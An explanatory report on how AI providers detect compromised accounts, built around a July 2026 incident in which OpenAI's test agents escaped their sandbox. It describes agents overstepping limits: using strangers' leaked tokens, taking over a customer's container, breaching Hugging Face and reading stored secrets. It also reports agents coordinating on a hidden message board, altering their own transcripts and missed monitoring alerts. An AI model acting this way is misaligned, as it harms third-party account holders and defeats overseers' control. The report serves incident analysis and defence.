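# Detecting compromised accounts at AI providers and finding out what an AI agent has done

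## Accounts, credentials and agents at AI providers

An AI provider is a company that sells access to AI models or hosts its customers' models, data, code or agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools, such as those for running code, sending messages or calling other services. To use a provider, a person or business (the customer) opens an account, and the provider then recognises the customer by a password or other secret. Anyone else who obtains the secret can do what the customer can do, and the provider's systems will treat the work as the customer's. An account is compromised when a person or program uses it without the holder's authorisation.

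A thief who takes over an account at an AI provider can immediately run expensive models and leave the owner with the bill. The account may also give the thief access to a business's mail, code and data. AI agents can be intruders too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and used other people's credentials while breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

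### What an account lets its user do

The simplest kind of provider sells access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another over the internet. The customer's program sends text, the model returns an answer, and the provider charges by the amount of text. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell this kind of access. An intruder in such an account can run models at the customer's expense and, depending on the permissions, create new API keys or read files the customer has uploaded.

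Large cloud companies sell models as one service among hundreds. An account at Google Cloud may also hold the customer's servers and databases. A user with enough permissions can switch on model services that the customer has never used, and intruders do this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on break-ins in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that in several of these break-ins, the victim had not activated the model services before the intruders came.

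Other providers rent out machines. Modal Labs runs its customers' programs on its own infrastructure and lets customers publish a program at a web address for others to call. An intruder can use such an account to pass traffic through a computer registered in somebody else's name. On a hub like Hugging Face, an account lets its user download private models and datasets and publish new ones. Permission to publish is probably more dangerous than permission to download, because other people download and run what is published there.

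Customers connect agent products to their email, calendars and files. The account itself may contain very little, but it gives access to whatever the customer has connected.

### Credentials and records

Suppose a bicycle shop uses an agent to answer customers' email about repairs. The owner signs in to a model API provider with a password. The password is a credential, which here means anything that proves to a service who is calling. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *credential* is stricter, requiring something that "authoritatively binds an identity" to a means of proof its holder controls.

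The shop's software can't type in a password, so the owner creates an API key, a long secret string that lets a program use the account without signing in, and pastes it into the software's settings. Under the strict definition, the key is a poor credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, explains that a fixed key does not prove identity, and that any person or program that has it can call the service. The post also describes API keys as giving broad access with no finer limits. This is slightly overstated, because some providers let customers restrict a key, and Sugue reports that Google and Mandiant advise limiting keys by model and usage.

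The agent also has to read the shop's mailbox, which another company runs. When the owner clicks "allow", the mail company issues an access token, which is a credential for one program or session, often limited in time and in what it permits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies the common type, the bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. The sample token in the standard lasts one hour. It comes with a "refresh" token that the program can use to get new access tokens, so a thief who steals both can keep access for more than an hour. Some newer schemes tie the access token to a secret that the program doesn't share, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it.

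The owner can put the key under a service account, an identity that represents a program. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes this as system access "rather than representing an individual user", and OpenAI limits each service account to a project. Anyone who later reads the records will see "repair-mail agent" instead of the owner's name. Many people instead give an agent their own login. NIST objects that this leaves a gap in accountability because the service can't tell the person from the agent.

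An audit log is a system's record of who did what on it and when. NIST's *audit log* glossary entry defines it as "a chronological record of system activities", including accesses and operations. If an account owner creates an API key at 10:14 on Monday, the provider's audit log records the time and the owner's name, provided the log is on. OpenAI's customers have to turn theirs on. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* lists the events the log covers: the creation and deletion of keys, invitations, changes to users and service accounts, failed logins, and changes to projects and settings. The list does not include calls to the model, so a thief who only uses an existing key to make such calls would not appear in the log.

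A transcript is the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, kept by the software that runs the agent. The shop's transcript would hold the customer's email, the model's reasoning about it, the look-up in the repair calendar and the reply. The reasoning is usually called the "chain of thought". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as a kind of "thinking aloud" in text. If a message leaves the shop at 02:40, the mail company's audit log has the time and the token, but only the transcript has the steps that led to the message.

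### Three situations that look alike

One night the shop's mail account sends four hundred messages to strangers. The recipients see the shop's address, and the mail company sees a valid token. This could have happened in at least three ways.

Someone may have stolen a credential and be using it from elsewhere. The owner then has to revoke it, find out how the thief got it and look for anything else they did.

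The shop may also have left a service open. Suppose it put a "try our repair assistant" page on the web without a sign-in, and a stranger got the assistant to send the mail. Nobody stole anything, and replacing the key would not help, because the page would keep working with the new one. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reports a real case from July 2026. A Modal customer had published an address at which anyone on the internet could run code, and OpenAI's agents ran theirs. What someone does through an open service can still be harmful. OpenAI found that its agent went on to exploit the application and take full control of the customer's container, the isolated compartment in which the program ran.

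The remaining possibility is that nobody broke in and the shop's own agent did more than the owner had asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published an everyday example in August 2026. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Only authorised parties held the credentials, but the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and took another customer off a waiting list. ASD (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it.

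The shop's transcripts help to separate these cases. If they contain the four hundred messages and, before them, the owner's instruction, the agent overreached. If they contain a stranger's request before the messages instead, the misuse more likely came through the web page. If the messages are in the mail company's log but not in the transcripts, someone else probably has the token. This works only if the transcripts are complete. Even then, some cases are mixed, such as when an agent overreaches because it followed instructions an outsider hid in an email.

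The label also depends on the point of view. For OpenAI, the July 2026 incident was a case of overreach because its agents went beyond their task, but for the people whose exposed credentials the agents picked up, it was ordinary unauthorised use of an account.

### One account or the whole platform

A platform compromise is a break-in to the provider's own systems, rather than to one customer's account. In its statement on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion at Hugging Face as "a platform-level compromise" and separately listed four accounts, on four services, that its models had entered with publicly exposed credentials.

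Who has to act depends on whether an attacker has stolen a customer's key or compromised the provider's platform. When a thief uses a customer's key, the provider's systems have worked as designed. The customer can usually end the matter by revoking the key, and other customers have no particular reason to worry. A platform compromise is a concern for every customer, but customers can't repair the fault or see how far it went, so the provider has to act.

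Providers have an obvious interest in attributing an incident to the customer's security rather than their own. Modal's chief technology officer told Nolan that its platform "was not compromised in any way", and OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its technical report. But an intruder still had full control of the customer's container. Incidents can also spread from customer accounts to the provider's own systems. OpenAI found that at Hugging Face, the agents combined ordinary users' credentials with flaws in the site's software to reach its production systems. A provider that finds a single compromised account therefore can't assume that the incident is limited to that account.

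### How credentials get out

Keys leak most simply when people publish them. A programmer pastes a key into code to test something, then uploads the code to GitHub, the largest public site for sharing software, with the key still inside. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in public GitHub uploads in 2025, 81% more than the year before. About 113,000 of them were keys for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. Part of the rise is due to more code being uploaded. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the number of public uploads grew by 43%, so the number of leaked AI secrets per upload rose by roughly 27%. The figures don't show how many of the secrets were misused.

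Experience with security does not prevent credential leaks. Krebs on Security, a news site, reported in May 2026 that a contractor for the US government's cybersecurity agency had kept a public GitHub repository with credentials for several highly privileged cloud accounts. Datasets can also leak credentials. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a single public dataset.

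Password-stealing malware is another route. It copies the passwords saved in a browser and often the session cookies, which are small files that keep a user signed in. With a stolen cookie, a thief may be able to continue a session in which the real user has already passed the second sign-in check, such as a code on a phone. Thieves can also get credentials through connected suppliers. If the bicycle shop lets a scheduling service hold a token for its mailbox, a break-in at the service exposes the mailboxes of the shop and the service's other clients. This can happen even if the shop has done nothing wrong, and the shop may be the last to find out.

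Agents increase the risk from all of these routes because they carry credentials from tool to tool. NIST mentions configuration files, logs and markdown files (plain-text notes that people often use to instruct agents) as places where keys are left unprotected. It also points out that an agent may ask its user for a password during a task, and the user may type it in.

### Who can see what

Four parties have a stake when something goes wrong. The provider runs the service. The account holder is the customer whose name is on the account. The operator runs the agent and gives it its task. The harmed outsider has no part in the arrangement, like the gym-goer who lost a place on the waiting list.

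| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests from all its accounts: time, credential, network address, volume | Who is really holding the credential; what the customer intended |
| Account holder | Own usage and bill; own keys; the audit log, if it is on; what staff meant to do | Other customers' accounts; who the intruder is |
| Operator of the agent | The instruction and the transcript | The logs of the services that the agent reached; whether an account's holder has noticed anything |
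| Outsider harmed | The damage; the logs of its own systems | Whose account or agent lies behind the traffic; the transcript |

The details vary with the provider and the contract, particularly whether the provider keeps the text of requests and who may read it. For each API key, OpenAI shows the account holder when the key was created, when it was last used and its owner, which is either a user or a service account. The owner is the identity to which the key belongs, but someone else may have used the key.

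One party can fill several of these roles. The bicycle shop is both account holder and operator. If a thief steals its key and runs another agent with it, the thief is that agent's operator, and the only transcript is on the thief's machine. In July 2026 OpenAI was both the operator of the intruding agents and a customer of Hugging Face, and it first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Each company held part of the evidence, and they connected their investigations only when they compared the credentials each had found.

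### What changes when the user is an agent

AI agents can carry out an intrusion without the pauses a human needs to read, think and sleep. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled errors and switched network addresses without an operator.

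An intruder does not need an agent to work fast. In one case that Sugue recounts, intruders made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, over 17 a second, which a simple script can do. But when a script meets something its author did not foresee, it stops or repeats itself, while an agent tries another way. NIST warns that agents may probe several paths to a goal and pick up forgotten credentials as they go, even when their own permissions are narrow. Speed and adaptability make it more important to shorten the time to notice, which is the time between the first unauthorised action and the moment someone responsible recognises it. An owner who checks the account on Monday mornings might once have caught a slow thief before losing much, but would discover an intruder that takes six hours only after it had finished.

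The harder problem is that legitimate traffic is automated too. Services have long looked for signs that a program has taken over a person's account, such as activity in the middle of the night, requests at an inhuman pace, and connections from a data centre. The bicycle shop's agent does all of these things in normal operation. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with counterparts in other countries, treats accountability as a separate group of risks. One of its scenarios, as Enterprise Security Tech summarises it, is a compromised agent with excessive permissions that approves payments or alters contracts while its entries in the audit log look legitimate.

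Making a detection rule stricter raises its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms with agents, because they make so many calls. If the shop's agent makes 20,000 harmless calls a day and the rule flags one in a thousand, the owner gets twenty false alarms a day.

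## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: whose accounts were used and who noticed

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing used the accounts of people who had no part in the work. OpenAI did not recognise until 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself, stopped it, reported it to the police and published a notice.

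Both companies later published chronologies, so this is probably the best documented case of its kind. Most of the dates on OpenAI's side come from its August 2026 technical report. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI was writing about its own failures and outside lawyers were closely involved in the response, though OpenAI does admit in the report to several missed warnings.

The agents behind the July break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Agents discovered that they could also use Artifactory to leave notes for each other and fetch things from the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the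 test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere.

### The accounts

The first known use of somebody else's account was minor. On 13 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a protein database file it needed. It guessed that the file might be on Hugging Face and searched there with an access token that a Hugging Face user had exposed publicly. Because OpenAI had given agents in this experiment web access, the agent didn't have to escape to do this, and the only thing to notice was that the token belonged to someone else.

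On 26 May, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and then to put a small relay program on the site. An agent ran a Google search through the relay. OpenAI says that this was unrelated work and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July break-in. That may well be right, but the owners' tokens were used either way.

On 10 July, an agent found the 14 credentials, checked that they allowed writing to Hugging Face, and posted them where other agents could pick them up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post accompanying the technical report, quotes the agent's reasoning: "We now have existing HF accounts."

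The agents also used an account at a storage service for software, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They found its credentials on 9 July in an archive of a pastebin, a site where people share snippets of text. They used the account until 13 July to store API responses, more credentials and attack code.

Also on 9 July, an agent looking for ExploitGym answers found an application that a Modal customer was running for a related test called CyberGym. The agent took control of the customer's container, which became a base for the attack on Hugging Face. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says the customer had published an endpoint (a web address that programs can call) with no sign-in, so anyone on the internet could use it to run code in the customer's sandboxes. He adds that the agent exploited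 a vulnerability in the customer's code and did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure. OpenAI agrees, and nothing in Hugging Face's account contradicts this, but OpenAI cites Modal's confirmation, so its agreement is not an independent finding.

OpenAI gave the count of four accounts on four services in its 28 July update to its original statement. The agents used one account to relay outgoing traffic and stage material, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which OpenAI says did not help them compromise Hugging Face. The update also mentions "a few" accounts that agents entered during other evaluations, but gives no number or details.

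OpenAI did not name the four services. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who identified Modal as one of them. Based on the uses described in the technical report, the Modal customer's account was presumably the relay and the Organization 1 account was presumably the data store. The owners of the two read-only accounts remain unidentified.

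The figure of four accounts covers only services other than Hugging Face. It leaves out the Hugging Face users whose tokens the agents found, of whom there could be as many as 21 if none of the three batches overlap. All four accounts are described as cases in which models used publicly exposed credentials, but the application in the Modal case required no sign-in. OpenAI's chronology lists a CyberGym API key that agents shared on 9 July with instructions for attacking the application, but OpenAI does not explain what the key was for. It is therefore unclear whether the Modal case involved a stolen credential.

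### The signals

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board; agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep inside the research network | OpenAI's responders | Traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory outage, then an alert | OpenAI's responders | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
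| Week of 13 July | Security signals that an AI system had sorted and correlated | Hugging Face | Shut the intruder out, replaced credentials, told the police |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI got in touch the next day |
| 17 July | OpenAI's enquiry, as a customer, about its own data | Hugging Face | OpenAI does not report the answer; by its account, it found evidence of a link only on 20 July |
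| 19 July | Alert for unusual identity-related calls in Artifactory | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | Compared evidence and recognised a single incident |

OpenAI recognized the incident on 20 July, about 55 days after the internal team's observation, 23 days after the port-sweep alert, and nine days after an agent first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets. The first figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the observation only to "around the same time" as the events of 26 May.

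One could also measure the delay in detection from 13 May, when a stranger's token was first used. OpenAI does not say when it discovered the token use in May. If it did so only in the investigation that followed the July alert, the delay was at least 67 days.

### Three chances before the break-in

OpenAI says that in late May a team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents on the internet that should not have been there. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom the team told.

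On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run, which looks like a bad decision now. A monitoring tool had picked up a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to see which services answer. Responders had traced it to ExploitGym agents and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but they may have expected ExploitGym to set off hacking alerts because it is a hacking test. Ordinary security alerts are hard to rely on during such tests because expected and dangerous behaviour look much the same from outside.

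On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

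The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the May team had seen it and the June responders had identified it. Rebuilding the server wiped the board as a side effect. Tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

OpenAI's chronology contains no further alert on its own side until 19 July, although the agents' messages were passing through a server that OpenAI ran. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later studied these messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined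 within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face noticed much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had first extracted secrets from one of the company's workers early on Saturday 11 July. If that week began on Monday, detection took at least about two days. It probably did not take much longer, because the last attacker action Hugging Face recovered dates from Monday afternoon.

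Hugging Face has a language model read its security records and separate signals that deserve attention from routine activity. Several of these signals, taken together, revealed the compromise. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), parts of which are reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, explains why this was hard. The agents took about 17,600 actions, the few that worked were hidden among thousands of failures, and no single event stood out much.

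Almost all of this happened over a weekend. One of Hugging Face's changes afterwards was to have severe signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that they had not done so reliably that weekend, though Hugging Face does not say so outright.

The attack may also have ended partly by chance. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity on the message board fell sharply late on 13 July.

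Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its servers. Neither its notice nor the published parts of its timeline mention it noticing the misuse of its customers' tokens, either in May or on 10 July. A provider can evidently be good at detecting intrusions into its own machines and still miss the misuse of individual accounts, where the requests arrive with valid credentials.

### How the two companies found the link

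On 17 July, a day after the public notice, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it did not yet suspect its own agents.

Two days later, the agents' activity inside OpenAI set off the investigation. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual calls associated with Artifactory's roles, which govern what each identity may do. OpenAI says that the agents' actions on its internal network that day were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Between the alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

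The responders then traced the agents' outside storage to the Organization 1 account and preserved the files in it. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

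The server address is much stronger evidence of a single incident than the matching credentials. Anyone could take the exposed credentials, so two unrelated intruders could hold the same ones. OpenAI writes only that the credential match made a single incident "possible".

OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, in a statement of 21 July that said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face's notice. It connected the break-in with its agents only because they did something suspicious on its own network six days after the intrusion ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection, or Hugging Face might have had to work it out from the server address.

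Other accounts give slightly different dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a write-up of the Black Hat talk, lists OpenAI's enquiry under 16 July. The technical report gives 17 July and is more reliable because it is later and more detailed.

The sources disagree more about when OpenAI knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post, that its agent was the source. If so, the enquiry of 17 July was less innocent than OpenAI presents it. This version is hard to reconcile with the credential match on 20 July, since OpenAI would have had little left to discover by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported on 22 July that Hugging Face had learned of OpenAI's responsibility only that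 week. 20 July seems more likely, though that date rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The reports agree on the order of events. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, also based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

### What the other account holders noticed

No source shows that Modal, its customer, the holder of the Organization 1 account or any of the token owners noticed anything before someone told them.

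Modal's first known statement came on 28 July, after Hugging Face had published its timeline, which mentioned a sandbox on an unnamed provider's infrastructure. Bubna said that Modal was "aware" of the address its customer had left open, but didn't say when or how the company had found out. Modal may have known earlier. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion, and may have contacted Modal or the customer by then, but this isn't clear from its account. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", so by then it was notifying at least some of them itself.

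Account holders who looked would presumably have found things they had not put there. The agents created a repository using one Hugging Face user's token in May and put relay programs on the site using two accounts. Over several days in July, they added material to the Organization 1 account, including a new label in an existing repository. But people rarely check accounts they aren't using, and someone whose token has sat in a public dataset for months has probably forgotten it exists.

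The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody noticed. Modal is the only one of these parties with a published description of what happened, and OpenAI has withheld the name of Organization 1. A token owner could have seen a strange repository, deleted it and replaced the token without any of these documents recording it.

### Whether present monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI now uses an AI system to monitor agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company says this monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

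The timing is plausible. The first secrets left Hugging Face's worker at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so a page in the first hours of 10 July would have been early enough. By then the agents had been using their new message board for more than a day, had taken over the Modal customer's container and were storing material in the Organization 1 account. OpenAI does not say which of these would have triggered the page.

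The agents were also open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A fairly simple monitor could have flagged that, and it would have needed to catch only one agent out of many. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of flagging any given agent on the board, and the chances were independent, it would miss all of 50 agents about once in 200 times. The chances would not really be independent, since the agents were discussing the same things, but having so many agents would still make it more likely that OpenAI caught at least one.

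OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations.

There are still reasons to doubt this result. OpenAI writes that, for its review of past training, it used lessons from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it succeeded on the July transcripts partly by recognising an example it had already seen. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and a system that flagged every agent would have passed its test perfectly. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand would have produced dozens of false alerts to investigate.

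A page also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June, people at OpenAI investigated an alert and had a largely correct explanation for it, but the run continued. OpenAI has since changed its paging rules so that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert. That change probably matters more to the claim than the quality of the monitor.

Hindsight also affects how the staff are judged, because the people on call in June did not know which alert would matter. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts they handled that month, so it's hard to tell how unusual the port sweep looked. The company itself seems undecided, since it writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*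 (2026) takes the harsher view that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This seems fair for the observation in May and the alert in June, even allowing for hindsight, because in both cases staff had seen agents doing things that the test environment was supposed to prevent.

### What outsiders were able to check

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the main independent check on OpenAI's account of the incident, but it contains little about who noticed it. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the investigation's scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

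This leaves out the use of tokens in May, the internal team's observation that month, and the 19 July alert and everything that followed. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm its contents, so the claim about current monitoring comes only from OpenAI.

Within those limits they had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. The first visit was meant to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again to provide a more complete set. The data still missed a small part of the activity. There was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents,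 which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

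METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They write that these concerns influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

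## How a provider can spot a compromised account

To catch the kind of token misuse that Hugging Face apparently missed in July 2026, a provider has to judge from the circumstances whether the right person is using a valid credential. It can look for leaked keys before anyone uses them, watch for changes in each account's activity, compare accounts, and examine what people send to the models.

### Finding leaked keys before anyone uses them

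Scanning for leaked keys works because many providers give their keys a recognisable format. A search pattern posted in *API key disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes one OpenAI key format as "sk-" followed by twenty letters or digits, the fixed string T3BlbkFJ, and twenty more letters or digits. The fixed string is the word "OpenAI" in a common text encoding. Little other text fits this format, so a program can search for it with few mistakes.

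GitHub checks public uploads against a list of such patterns. When it finds a match, it sends the details to a web address chosen by the issuing company, according to GitHub's documentation for issuers. In private repositories with scanning switched on, it instead alerts the administrators and the person who uploaded the code. The site that finds a key usually can't cancel it. *Automatic response to leaked secrets*, from GitHub's competitor GitLab, describes how GitLab revokes its own leaked tokens immediately but can only notify Amazon about Amazon's.

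The next step depends on the issuer. OpenAI joined GitHub's programme in 2021, and GitHub (2021) said the whole process, from upload to disabled key, takes "just a few seconds". OpenAI says on its current help page on account security that it will immediately disable any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. Anthropic joined in August 2024 (GitHub, 2024). It says on its support page that it deactivates the key automatically and emails the user.

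Other companies promise less. Replicate (2024), which hosts models, promises "proper steps to protect your account". GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) adds Lovable, an AI app builder, and says that Lovable will take "appropriate action". Either phrase could mean revoking the key or only sending an email. GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025) lists keys for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, among the patterns its scanner recognises, but the list doesn't show what Microsoft does about a match.

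Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, restricts a leaked key instead of revoking it. Hercz's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials* describes uploading a key to GitHub on purpose in March 2023. AWS restricted the key after 67 seconds. A stranger's program tried it 13 seconds later, and AWS's warning email arrived just under two minutes after the upload. This was a single test, but it shows how little time a provider has. When SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, posted test keys on GitHub, strangers tried them within minutes. Nearly all of those attempts came from one company, so some of the people who try leaked keys may be researchers.

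According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the company scans each upload to its site with TruffleHog, an open-source tool from Truffle Security. If the tool confirms that a secret works, Hugging Face emails the uploader, who can turn these emails off. Hugging Face also lets anyone who finds a leaked Hugging Face token revoke it. This is sensible, because someone who holds the token could do far more harm by using it than by revoking it.

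Emailing the uploader doesn't help much when keys leak in datasets. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) counts 8,482 working AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets on Hugging Face. Most of these datasets are copies of public code repackaged for training models, so the uploader usually doesn't own the keys and has no easy way to reach the people who do. After an earlier breach, Hugging Face told customers that it had improved its ability to find leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them", according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. OpenAI's agents still found usable leaked tokens in July 2026.

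Scanning misses keys that thieves take with malware or buy privately, since these never appear in public. It also fails when a key was supposed to be public. Google's older keys identified a project to services such as Maps, and developers put them openly in web pages. If someone later switched on Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old key could call those too. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports finding nearly 3,000 exposed keys. Truffle Security told Google about the problem in November 2025, and Google at first replied that this was intended behaviour. Google has since introduced "auth keys", each tied to a service account, and promises in its guide to Gemini keys that its systems will quickly stop the use of any that leak. The guide set September 2026 as the date for rejecting the older type.

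Scanning intrudes little on privacy, because the scanner reads text that is already public. But confirming that a key works means using it. Truffle Security also used the leaked keys to read some owners' contact details and the previous month's spending, although it says it is notifying every owner it could identify.

### Changes in how an account is used

A provider can look for stolen keys by comparing each new request with the account's past requests. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has always called one cheap model from one rented server, through the same software library. If requests made with its key start going to the most expensive model, from another country and through a different library, the provider can give each change a score and flag the key when the total passes a threshold.

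A sudden jump in usage is the most obvious signal. Zuplo, which sells API management software, retells the case of a developer who usually spent $180 a month on Google's services and ran up $82,314 in charges on 11 and 12 February 2026, about 38 years of normal spending. *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a guide by the Google engineer Yankulin, says that an abnormally high number of calls usually means someone has stolen the key. That may be true of customers who already suspect a theft. Across all customers, product launches and big one-off jobs probably account for most jumps in usage. A patient thief can also stay below the alert threshold, especially by spreading the work over many keys.

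A new network or country is a weaker sign of compromise than it used to be. Customers run their software on cloud computers whose addresses change and which they share with thousands of others, and a thief can rent a machine in the same data centre. Some businesses also run a gateway, a program that holds their keys for several AI providers and passes on their staff's requests. If a thief sends requests through the victim's gateway, they reach the provider from the usual address. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that Amazon has found AI agents searching the internet for unprotected gateways.

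When a person signs in, the provider can check whether the browser or phone is new. When a program sends requests, the provider can instead check the label that the program's software library attaches to each one. In Hercz's test, the stranger's requests carried the label of an Amazon library for the programming language Go, running on Linux. A business that writes all its software in Python would have had good reason to be alarmed. But the caller chooses this label, so an attacker can copy the victim's.

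Calls at unusual hours are weak evidence of a compromised account if the customer's agents work all night. A change of model is also ambiguous, because many customers switch when a new one comes out.

Shared keys weaken all of these signals. If five employees in three countries use the same key, their activity either triggers constant alarms or creates a pattern so broad that an intruder's use fits in. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* forbids sharing and tells businesses to give each person a separate key. It also describes how customers can list permitted network addresses, so that even a valid key fails from any other address. The provider then doesn't have to guess whether a new network is suspicious, but this suits only customers whose addresses stay fixed.

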